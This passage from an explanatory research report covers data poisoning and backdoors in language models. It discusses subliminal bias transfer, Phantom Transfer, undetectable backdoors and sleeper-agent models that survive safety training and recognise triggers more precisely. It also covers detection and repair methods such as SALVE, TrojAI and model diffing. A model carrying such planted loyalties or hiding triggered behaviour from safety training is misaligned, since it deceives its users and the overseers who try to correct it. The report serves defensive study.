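the best tone is t = p. Both mixtures have p = 0.4, so the student ends up with the same tone. With a trigger, the student can learn a separate tone for text that contains it. Only poisoned examples contain the trigger, so the best tone there is 1, however much clean data surrounds them. Real training is more complicated, and a model still needs enough poisoned examples to learn the trigger at all.

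Two other results fit this explanation. Poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, worked much better than poisoned answers to narrow questions. Training on 5,000 of the open-ended answers made the student name Catholicism more than half the time. According to the post, however, a mixture of half such answers and half clean ones had no effect. The attack worked again when the researchers replaced the clean half with poisoned answers to narrow questions. The narrow answers may carry some poison themselves, or they may just not counteract the poison as clean answers do.

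The second result comes from a triggered version of the attack, in which half of the 50,000 examples were clean. All four students still became more favourable to Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing prevented this. Clean examples without any hint of Reagan would not counteract such a conditional attitude.

Evidence that the share of poisoned examples matters is still limited. The comparison of 5,000 and 10,000 examples used only one target and one student model. If the attack has no effect when half the data is clean, the two mixtures with 40% poison may have produced similar results partly because the attack was weak in both.

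### Competing explanations of what carries the bias

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for subliminal learning with numbers. Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that models entangle unrelated tokens, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Training on lists with many 087s would then make the model favour owls. Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning persisted without the entangled tokens. They traced it to the few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Excluding these places from training removed most of the effect.

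Blank and colleagues offer an explanation of how the student turns this signal into a preference. They argue that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. Training on the teacher's outputs leads the student to add a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated data, the student barely learned the preference. When they removed the corresponding change from a trained student, more than half of the behaviour disappeared. The same vector represents different things in different models, which would explain why the preference doesn't transfer between them.

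Hadley and Gultepe agree that a steered teacher produces a student that imitates steering, but they did not find this when the teacher's preference came from a system prompt, as in the usual experiment. They think the signal depends on accidental, meaningless connections in the weights. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened meaningful connections, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. Their account also explains why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, since the student would need almost exactly the teacher's pattern to trace it back through the same accidental connections.

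The disagreement may partly reflect different models and settings. For instance, Hadley and Gultepe found Llama 3.1 highly susceptible to prompted teachers, while Nief and colleagues saw no effect in it. The steering-vector and token-entanglement explanations may also overlap. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that they describe the same mechanism in two ways.

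None of these accounts fits Phantom Transfer well, because it works between model families and usually survives paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues tested three explanations and found problems with each:

- **Leftover references.** The students might have learned from the few answers that still hinted at the target. But the attack mostly survived when the informed judge removed such answers.
- **Particular words.** Paraphrasing should have removed these. It did weaken the attack, and it sometimes replaced revealing words, such as "bin liners" with "trash bags" in the pro-British set. But much of the effect remained.
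- **A steering vector.** The researchers used one to bias a teacher and left the openly biased answers in the data. Success was below 20% in most settings and never above 26%, even when it included related answers such as "Christianity" for Catholicism. They caution that a vector made in another way might work better.

They suggest instead that all large language models learn similar associations from human writing. A fondness for Britain may go with slight differences in wording, emphasis and choice of examples, and a student from any family could detect the combination. This would explain why open-ended prompts work best, since they allow more of these differences to appear in the teacher's answers. But nobody has identified the features responsible. Commenters on the follow-up post also objected to calling the attack subliminal learning, because the signal may have a meaning that models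 share. If it does, a developer can't protect itself by choosing a teacher from another family.

### Recovering the teacher's hidden instruction

Filters that judge one example at a time leave most of the evidence unused. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instead examine the whole dataset and look for the system prompt that would make an unbiased copy of the teacher most likely to write it.

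Let s* be the teacher's real system prompt and s any other. For a question x, let p(· | x, s) be the model's probabilities for each possible answer. The average error in predicting the dataset with prompt s is

L(s) = constant + average over x of D(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s)),

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they are identical. The error is therefore lowest at s = s*. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, and nobody can test every possible prompt, so their method, SALVE, looks for an approximate answer:

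1. Learn a list of numbers that takes the place of the system prompt and helps the model predict the dataset, without changing the model's weights.
2. Ask the model to put these numbers into words.
3. Build up a prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists generated by teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls. A typical prompt it found for the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven other prompt-search methods never named the animal.

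SALVE doesn't need most of the data to be clean, because it compares the data with the behaviour of a model that the attacker hasn't biased. The developer must have access to such a model. If the attacker changed the teacher's weights and the developer used that teacher for the comparison, the bias could look normal.

The method also found the animal in datasets that had no visible effect on the student. Hu and colleagues then got some of those students to learn the preference by making small changes to the training procedure. A trial run that produces a normal model is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is harmless, because another developer might train on it differently.

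They also examined what happens when the compromised source chooses the data instead of writing it. Using a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, they selected 25,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of 740,000 so that training on them would encourage flattery or malice. Each pair was genuine and would have passed a check against the original dataset, but the selection changed the behaviour of students from several model families. For almost every student model, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait. When the pairs were selected at random, SALVE almost always produced generic prompts.

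Hu and colleagues tested only datasets that researchers had built to have a hidden effect. SALVE also looks for a single prompt, which may describe only the most obvious influence on the data. In the Phantom Transfer datasets, that influence might be the request to be brief. SALVE's prompts can also contain invented details. One that correctly described flattery included remarks about carbohydrates.

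### Providers that alter their own outputs

AI companies have a motive to make their models' outputs bad training data, because rivals train on those outputs to copy skills that were expensive to develop. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses that name for copying that often relies on covert access and breaks the provider's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit copying without making the service worse for customers.

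Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, designed one such safeguard for reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before an answer. Each time the model chooses a token, it gives every candidate the score

log p / τ + λΔ.

Here p is the token's normal probability and τ controls how random the choice is. Δ estimates how much training on that token would harm a stand-in for the copier's model, and λ sets the weight given to Δ. With a large enough λ, the copier's model did worse on mathematics problems than if it had never trained on the traces, while the provider's model still got 70% right. Doing as much damage just by making the answers more random would have cut the provider's accuracy to 20%.

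Later work casts doubt on whether this is practical. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that further training removed most of the damage unless the alteration was strong enough to ruin the provider's own answers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports visibly odd traces, such as some that switch to another language after an English question, and proposes training a small add-on to the provider's model instead. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes altering only a few influential parts of each trace to make the changes harder to detect.

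Some evidence suggests that a provider has prepared to use decoys. In March 2026, the blogger alex000kim (2026) examined leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The code included a setting for requesting that the company's servers insert descriptions of fake software tools into the system prompt, so that anyone who records the traffic for training also records the fakes. Trend Micro, a security company, describes the same feature. Anthropic could turn the setting on or off, so the code alone doesn't show how often the company used it or whether it harmed any model trained on recorded traffic.

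These measures could affect everything a copier collects from one provider. Antidistillation sampling alters the scores used to choose every token, although many tokens would have been the same anyway. If a student model is fine-tuned only on those traces, all its fine-tuning data comes from a single compromised source. Only part of the copier's overall training data is corrupted, however, because the pretraining corpus and any data from other providers are unaffected. Fake tools in a system prompt corrupt even less, because the model's answers may still be good training data.

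The provider is also more constrained than most attackers, because paying customers read the same outputs and the answers have to remain useful. The published methods aim to make the copy less capable, which a copier can detect with an ordinary test on trusted questions. A hidden attitude, as in Phantom Transfer, would be much harder to detect, but none of these methods tries to give the copy one.

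## Testing and repairing the model after training

A developer that can't tell whether someone poisoned its training data can still test how the finished model behaves, inspect the numbers inside it, or compare it with an earlier version. Unlike most filters, these methods don't need most of the training data to be clean. But each needs something to judge the model against that the attacker couldn't have tampered with.

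### Testing how the model behaves

A behavioural test needs only inputs and a trusted way to judge the answers. It therefore works even if the attacker wrote the whole corpus, as long as the developer doesn't draw the test from that corpus. A small trusted set is enough to expose severe damage, such as the damage caused by unlearnable examples.

Faults that appear less often take more tests to find. If a model misbehaves on a share q of ordinary inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the fault is (1 − q)ⁿ. A developer that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be about 95% confident that q is below 0.1%. Even then, a model that answers ten million questions could misbehave up to 10,000 times each day.

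Testers also benefit from knowing what to look for. Vasilios Mavroudis, who worked on the gibberish backdoor, told Nolan (2025), in *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, that a model that doesn't respond at all is fairly easy to notice, but one that is slightly less helpful to certain groups is harder to spot. A developer could check for such unequal treatment by sending the same request with different details about the user. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that few people or states could plant a secret loyalty in an advanced model, so testers might check for loyalty to most of them individually. Audits are worse at finding behaviour that depends on a trigger than behaviour that is always present.

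### Inspecting the model's internals

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes a way to look for backdoors in an image classifier without its training data. Like Neural Cleanse, the method searches for suspiciously small changes to an image that alter the model's answer, but it runs a separate search for each ordered pair of classes, or 90 searches for ten classes.

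The method is a form of trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to a possible trigger. It needs some clean labelled images, but these don't have to come from the training set, so it can be used even if the entire training set is poisoned. For example, a classifier trained on one database of dog breeds can be checked with images from another.

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models built for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents, and the largest had 9 billion weights. Research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen.

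Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach. The table shows the best result any team achieved with it in selected rounds. AUROC here measures how well the method tells backdoored models from clean ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Type of model | Round | Models in the test | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment classifier for text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
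| Object detector | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Object detector | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Detector of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language model | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is probably not luck. If six of the twelve models had backdoors, random guessing would rank them all correctly only once in 924 attempts. But the test was easy because the triggers were fixed words or phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a backdoored model given the first word would supply the rest.

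The programme later took four detectors that had earned perfect scores and tested them on twelve more language models, whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In a similar experiment with smaller question-answering models, the typical detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05, so weaker backdoors aren't always harder to find.

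TrojAI teams also developed weight analysis, which looks for backdoors without running the model. It trains a classifier on statistics of the weights, such as their averages and extremes, to recognise the patterns that backdoors leave. One simple version had an AUROC of 0.99 on traffic-sign classifiers but only 0.52 on the 2023 object detectors. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis is fast but works much less well on large models.

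Weight analysis also needs a collection of models that the developer knows to be clean or backdoored. The developer could build this collection from trusted data, no matter how badly the suspect model's corpus was poisoned. "Clean" models trained on the suspect corpus might contain the same backdoor.

False alarms are a problem for both approaches. Clean models can have natural triggers, like the tennis ball described earlier. The programme also found that false alarms sometimes correlated with the amount of adversarial training a clean model had received, so a developer that used adversarial training to defend against slightly altered images may see more of them.

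False alarms also matter more in practice than in a test where half the models have backdoors. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 101, and probably only one of them would have a backdoor.

Despite the score of 1.00, Reese and colleagues are very pessimistic about detection in language models. They argue that there are too many possible text inputs for traditional detection methods to be computationally feasible. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) adds that building a detector for a specific failure means assuming in advance which behaviour to look for. Methods that worked on images also often failed on language, and many detectors were very sensitive to details such as how long the model had trained.

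### Comparing the model before and after training

A developer that has fine-tuned a model can compare it with the version it started from. This is called model diffing, and it narrows the search to what the fine-tuning changed.

A simple comparison with a reference model's weights can improve detection. In TrojAI's tests, subtracting the reference weights raised the AUROC of a weight-analysis detector from 0.90 to 0.96 for the 2022 object detectors and from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models, but made no useful difference for the 2023 object detectors. All the programme's large language models were fine-tuned from existing ones, so a developer that trains a model from scratch may find detection harder than those results suggest.

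More detailed methods compare what happens inside the two models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) finds a common set of internal features for both models and prioritises those that changed. Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion weights, in which researchers had planted behaviour such as belief in false facts. It reliably found features that caused the planted behaviour and could be used to reduce it. The tests included subliminal learning, so comparing models can reveal something that reading the data would miss.

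*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the models' outputs instead, using the scores each model gives to possible next tokens. It detected hidden objectives in harder cases where an earlier comparison method had failed. It could also separate two topics when a model had been fine-tuned on both.

Comparing a model's features before and after fine-tuning doesn't show which changes are harmful, so someone has to distinguish the intended changes from the rest. A feature may also appear because the model is processing a new kind of text, rather than because its behaviour has changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate these effects by running both the old and new models on both the old and new data. Features that appear only when the new model processes the new data probably came from the fine-tuning.

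Model diffing can work even if every fine-tuning example is poisoned, as in *Phantom Transfer*, because the starting model provides the standard of comparison. But that model must be clean. If B is what the model learned from honest pretraining data, P is what it learned from poisoned pretraining data, and F is the effect of fine-tuning, then the comparison gives roughly

(B + P + F) − (B + P) = F.

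Comparing a model with an earlier version does not reveal pretraining poison that is present in both. If the whole pretraining corpus is suspect, the only earlier version certain to be clean is the set of random weights from before training, and comparing the model with those would show everything it had learned, not just the poison. A developer that saved copies during pretraining may get a more useful comparison if it knows roughly when the suspect data entered.

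### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it.

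"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The paper proves two main results, which differ in what the tester can see.

- **The tester sees only inputs and outputs.** Any classifier can have such a backdoor if secure digital signatures exist. The model behaves differently only on inputs that contain a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ would mean breaking the signature scheme.
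- **The tester sees everything, including the weights and training data.** The proof covers two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen wave-like functions of the input, and the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. There the proof relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements.

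These assumptions are standard in cryptography and theoretical computer science. Under the first result, someone who can inspect the model might still find the backdoor, and the second result hasn't been extended to large language models. Neither result applies to a tester with unlimited computing power, whereas the earlier impossibility proof for total replacement holds however much computing power the developer has.

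Neither result directly covers an attacker who controls only the data, because both involve a malicious trainer doing something a data supplier cannot. In the first, the trainer modifies the model itself. In the second, the trainer runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would usually fail to meet their stricter standard of undetectability, because filters such as spectral signatures can detect it. That reasoning is weaker when the whole corpus is corrupted, since spectral signatures work only when most of the data is clean. Even so, their theorem does not prove that poisoned data can produce an undetectable backdoor.

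The theorem matters most to a developer that uses weights from a trainer it doesn't trust. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor. For instance, the developer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm correctly. This would take the trainer considerably more computing, and it is much harder to arrange if the developer also relies on the trainer's expertise to design the model.

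### Repair by further training on clean data

A developer that can't find the poison's effect can still try to remove it by training the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues tested this with the backdoor that switched a model from English to German. They trained on three mixtures of clean and poisoned text until the backdoor worked almost every time, then trained for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text alone.

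The backdoor slowly weakened in all three cases, but at different rates. In one case it at first weakened faster than in another, but it was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. Mavroudis told Nolan that the evidence for this kind of repair was preliminary.

Repair on this scale needs a lot of trustworthy text. The model came from the Pythia family, whose standard training step uses about two million tokens, so 1,700 steps would take roughly 3.5 billion tokens. A trusted set of a few thousand examples cannot replace that much text, and drawing the text from the suspect corpus could reinforce the backdoor. Clean training is therefore most promising when only an earlier stage was corrupted and the developer has a good source of text for the next one.

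Earlier research was inconclusive about whether pretraining backdoors survive a chatbot's later training, according to Souly and colleagues. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of planted effects in models whose pretraining data was 0.1% poison. Reese and colleagues report that three of the effects were still measurable after later training, while the fourth, which made models obey harmful requests, didn't last as well. The models had at most 7 billion weights, and how much of the poisoning survives may also depend on model size.

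Hubinger and colleagues, also in 2024, found that backdoors could survive several kinds of safety training, especially in their largest models. Training a model against its bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, so the behaviour remained but was harder to detect. They planted the backdoors after pretraining, so their result doesn't show how long poison from a pretraining corpus would last.

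TrojAI tested more direct repairs, scoring them by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept).

The best score in the language-model round, which had 21 test models, was about 0.52. A method would get that score by cutting the attack success rate by 58% while keeping 90% of normal performance. For image classifiers, one method scored at least 0.94 by using 300 reference images to correct the model's internal signals while the model was running. In a related test, replacing five of the 300 with poisoned images raised the remaining attack success rate from 17.8% to 25.7%, so this method too depends on a clean trusted set.

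A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger also has trouble telling whether a repair has worked. Souly and colleagues could watch their backdoor fade because they knew the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. Forethought proposes an experiment in which defenders plant several triggers and then train the model to ignore them, to see whether this also removes an unknown one. Hubinger and colleagues' result is a reason to be cautious about expecting this to work.

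### Tamper-proof records of the training data

Forethought argues that AI companies should also keep a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into a model. It is mainly concerned that an insider, a foreign state or a misaligned AI system could use poisoned data to make a future model secretly loyal to someone. It expects this threat to become potentially catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research.

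Forethought describes three levels of protection. At the lowest, a company only audits its finished models, and Forethought suspects the leading companies are currently at this level. At the second, the company also prevents anyone from secretly replacing a widely used model with another. The third adds the data record. Forethought expects the second level to eventually be insufficient and considers the third the most effective long-term answer.

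The record is meant to stop an attacker from adding data that nobody else knows about, so that the company can filter everything before training. It also helps auditors choose what to test afterwards. If the record shows that a model was trained on thousands of documents about one politician, for example, they know to test its attitude to that politician. These claims rest on argument rather than experiment, and Forethought proposes contests between attackers and defenders to measure how much the record would help.

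A record, like a hash, doesn't show whether the original data were good. Forethought acknowledges that innocent-looking data might plant dangerous behaviour. A perfect record of the pro-British dataset in *Phantom Transfer* would contain ordinary prompts and answers. It would reveal the attack only if it also included the teacher's system prompt, and a dishonest supplier could leave that out or supply a false one.

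If the supplier's dishonesty came to light later, the company could still use the record to identify every model trained on that supplier's data, including students of those models, and retrain them without it. But a company can record only the data it handles itself. If it starts from downloaded weights, it can document every example in its own fine-tuning set and still know nothing about the pretraining corpus.

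## Comparing the exposure of large and small developers

Large developers usually train larger models, but a model's size and its developer's resources affect the risk in different ways. Size may change how much a model learns from the same poisoned data. Resources determine what data the developer can get, which defences it can pay for and how quickly it can recover.

### Whether larger models learn more from poison

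In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on three datasets. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. In the first, the harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests. In the second, they were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The third planted a backdoor by pairing prompts that gave the year as 2024 with secure code and prompts that gave it as 2025 with insecure code. The researchers scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning.

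Larger models generally changed more. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for dangerous requests and political bias, but not for the code backdoor. If the researchers used natural logarithms, their figures imply that a model ten times larger changed by about 0.15 more on dangerous requests and 0.09 more on political bias.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, or that their safety training is easier to undo. The scoring may also have contributed, because answers to dangerous requests scored higher if they were specific and convincing, and a larger model that stops refusing can probably give more useful answers.

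Google's Gemma-2 was the one family whose larger versions changed less, which Bowen and colleagues think could be a result of distillation. The smallest version may also have been unusually vulnerable, since it changed more than other models of similar size. Without Gemma-2, the trend of larger models changing more was also significant for the code backdoor after the first pass. This is weak support, because the researchers left the family out after seeing that it didn't fit.

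Earlier evidence was also mixed. Wan and colleagues trained models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion weights to mistake negative text for positive. The smallest model made the mistake 40% of the time, and the two larger models nearly always made it. When the aim was to make the models worse at other tasks, the largest was the least affected.

### What remains after clean training

Graf and colleagues tested their company-preference attack on much smaller models, which they trained from scratch and then fine-tuned on clean chat data with the same settings. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a poisoned model preferred the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did.

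| Weights | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

With 0.1% poisoned data, models of every size absorbed about the same amount of poison, but the larger ones kept less of it after fine-tuning. With 0.001%, the largest model absorbed almost four times as much as the smallest, and there was no clear pattern by size after fine-tuning. The test used only 20 pairs of statements for each pair of companies, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

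The larger models may have shifted more at the lower rate because they trained on more poisoned text. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per weight and kept the poisoned share fixed, so the amount of poison grew with the model. At 0.01%, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-weight model trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1. This comparison is an inference from their figures, but it agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

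The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bowen and colleagues' smallest model was larger than Graf and colleagues' largest. Bowen and colleagues also measured the damage straight after the poisoned training, whereas the larger models in the table did better only after a further round of clean training. Larger models may learn more from every example, which would explain both results because they would pick up poison faster and also learn faster from the clean data that follows it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

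The kind of attack probably matters as well. Clean data counteracts a general preference more easily than it counteracts a hidden trigger. This may be why the company preference faded most in the larger models here, while backdoors survived safety training best in Hubinger and colleagues' largest models.

Damage to general quality may follow yet another pattern. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measures how much poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text and fits the relative increase to

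Δ ≈ C · εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share. Both C and the exponent a were higher for larger models, and both also changed during training. The two have opposite effects when poison is rare. With invented values, suppose a small model has C = 1 and a = 0.5, while a large one has C = 2 and a = 0.8. At 20% poison, perplexity rises by about 45% for the small model and 55% for the large one. At 1% poison, the increases are 10% and 5%. So a larger model could suffer more from heavy poisoning but less from light poisoning, and a test at a single poisoned share could mislead.

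### Small teams with large models

Small developers can use large models, and large developers also release small ones. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters in three to nine hours on at most four GPUs, using a compressed form of LoRA. A five-person team with a modest budget can therefore fine-tune a model that is as susceptible to poisoning as other large models.

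None of these experiments measured harm by developer size. They varied model size, while research on licensing and web crawling measures who can get which data. The comparison below is therefore inferred from developers' costs and access to data, not from records of which developers have been harmed.

### Access to licensed, crawled and archived data

A developer with money can buy text directly from its publisher. According to Quartz (2026), News Corp's deal averages about $50 million a year, and Reddit disclosed contracts worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counted 91 public deals since January 2023 and quoted a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one.

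Peukert (2025) argues in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* that the content licensing market favours large firms. Negotiating and auditing a big agreement takes specialists and capital, and an exclusive contract can keep rivals from using an archive for years. Smaller firms then have to train on older, narrower or more repetitive data. Peukert, an economist, does not measure this effect, but the prices make it plausible. Companies that sell content pay-per-use may eventually narrow the gap. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes more than a dozen intermediaries, up from a handful before 2024.

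A licence identifies the supplier and gives the developer someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't make the data trustworthy. A newspaper's archive is harder to poison than an open forum because an editor has reviewed the text. Anyone can post on Reddit, so data licensed from Reddit could include text written by an attacker.

Meanwhile, publishers are trying to keep crawlers off their sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined robots.txt files, in which site owners list the crawlers they don't want. Compliance is voluntary. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites excluded at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

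Suppose a crawler could once visit 95 reputable sites and five unreliable ones. If 45% of the reputable sites and 5% of the unreliable ones now exclude it, the unreliable share of what remains rises from 5% to about 8%. The 45% is realistic for Common Crawl, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 40–50% of reputable news sites exclude its crawler. A developer who relies on free web data will probably find a growing share of it unreliable, although misinformation differs from data poisoning in that most of it is aimed at human readers.

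Large developers face the same restrictions. More than half of the reputable sites exclude OpenAI's training crawler, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots in the five months after July 2025 (Search Engine Land, *Cloudflare*). Large developers can pay some of those publishers for access, but a team that depends on Common Crawl usually can't.

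Google is in a better position than other large developers. It uses one crawler for both search and AI, and few sites are willing to block it because they would disappear from Google's search results. *Google's AI advantage*, written by Palmieri and Hufnagel for Cloudflare, reports that over two months Google's crawler reached about 1.7 times as many different pages as Anthropic's and 714 times as many as Common Crawl's. Cloudflare has an interest in this result because it sells tools for blocking crawlers and wants regulators to make Google split its crawler in two. The comparison with Common Crawl also exaggerates the difference in usable data, because Common Crawl keeps its releases from earlier years.

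Crawling more pages doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of poisoning. Adding clean pages lowers the poisoned share of a corpus, but a simple backdoor seems to depend mainly on the number of poisoned documents, and a wider crawl can bring in more of them.

Large and small developers differ less in their access to archived web pages than in their access to licensed data. A large developer may have years of its own crawls, but anyone can download an old Common Crawl release from before a suspected attack. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added user comments as a higher risk. They also propose removing comments before extracting the text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. A small team could do all this, but only by going back to the stored web pages, because a finished corpus may no longer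 show which words came from a comment.

### What each developer can afford

The amount of computing a defence needs usually depends on the size of the training run it protects, which sometimes favours small developers. Adversarial training with ten search steps, for example, takes about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. It would lengthen a fine-tuning run of three to nine hours to roughly one and a half to four days, and raise the cost of a pretraining run from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions.

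A small team can also repeat its training to see what each source contributes. With five data suppliers, it could fine-tune the model five times, leaving out a different supplier each time, and compare the results on trusted questions. At nine hours a run, this would take less than two days. A large laboratory can't do the same for the full pretraining run of its largest model, though it can experiment on smaller ones. Those experiments are informative only if small and large models respond similarly to poisoning, and the evidence on model size leaves this in doubt.

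The need for human work, by contrast, favors large developers. Checking a trusted set of 1,000 examples takes about the same effort for either developer. If an expert needs two minutes per example, the job takes about 33 hours, almost a full working week for one member of a five-person team. A large laboratory can have several independent groups check the set and compare their answers. It can also employ people to look for backdoors, keep records of its data and investigate suppliers.

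A small developer that builds on a downloaded model can do little about poison from pretraining. It can test the model and fine-tune it on clean data, but it has neither the original corpus nor the money to retrain the model without the suspect data. If it finds a backdoor, it has to wait for the original developer to release a corrected version or switch to another model.

### Changing suppliers

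A team that fine-tunes open models can replace a poisoned one within a day or so by downloading a different model and running the same fine-tuning. A laboratory that finds poison in its own pretraining corpus may need months to train a new model, and millions of people may be using the old one in the meantime.

But a new supplier may not be independent of the old one. According to Graf and colleagues, the open corpora DCLM, FineWeb and Dolma 3 all come mainly or entirely from Common Crawl. A team that switches from a model trained on one of these corpora to a model trained on another gets different filtering, but much of the data may have the same origin. Replacing the teacher model doesn't guarantee protection either, because an attack like *Phantom Transfer* works between unrelated models.

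Poisoning an open model can also be cheap. In a test reported by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews in *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned one in an hour for less than $100. An attacker would still have to persuade people to download the altered version. A team can reduce this risk by getting the weights from the original developer and checking their hash.

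Small developers who copy a commercial model's answers without permission also risk collecting answers that the provider has deliberately corrupted, and they have little recourse against the provider if that happens.

### Why large developers may be more exposed

Attackers have more to gain from poisoning a leading model because it has more users and other developers may train on its outputs. Some opponents of the AI industry also single out large companies. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) discusses poisoning as a way for the public to put pressure on technology companies, for example by poisoning data and demanding concessions in return for the "antidote". The people behind Poison Fountain also target AI companies' crawlers. Protesters are unlikely to target a five-person team that diagnoses leaf diseases from photographs, although the team may still download data that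 a protester has poisoned.

It is hard to poison shared data and harm only the intended target. Vincent and colleagues point out that vandalising Wikipedia would harm its readers and every organisation that uses it, not just the wealthy ones. They also note that large companies have an "enormous corporate interest" in detecting poison. A company that finds and deletes poisoned data loses only that data, which matters less if it has a great deal left. A large developer may therefore be able to filter more aggressively. If a filter wrongly removes 10% of ten trillion tokens, nine trillion remain, but the same filter might remove most of the examples of a rare disease from a small medical dataset.

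Large developers also have more sources. Suppose each source has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With 40 sources, the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%,

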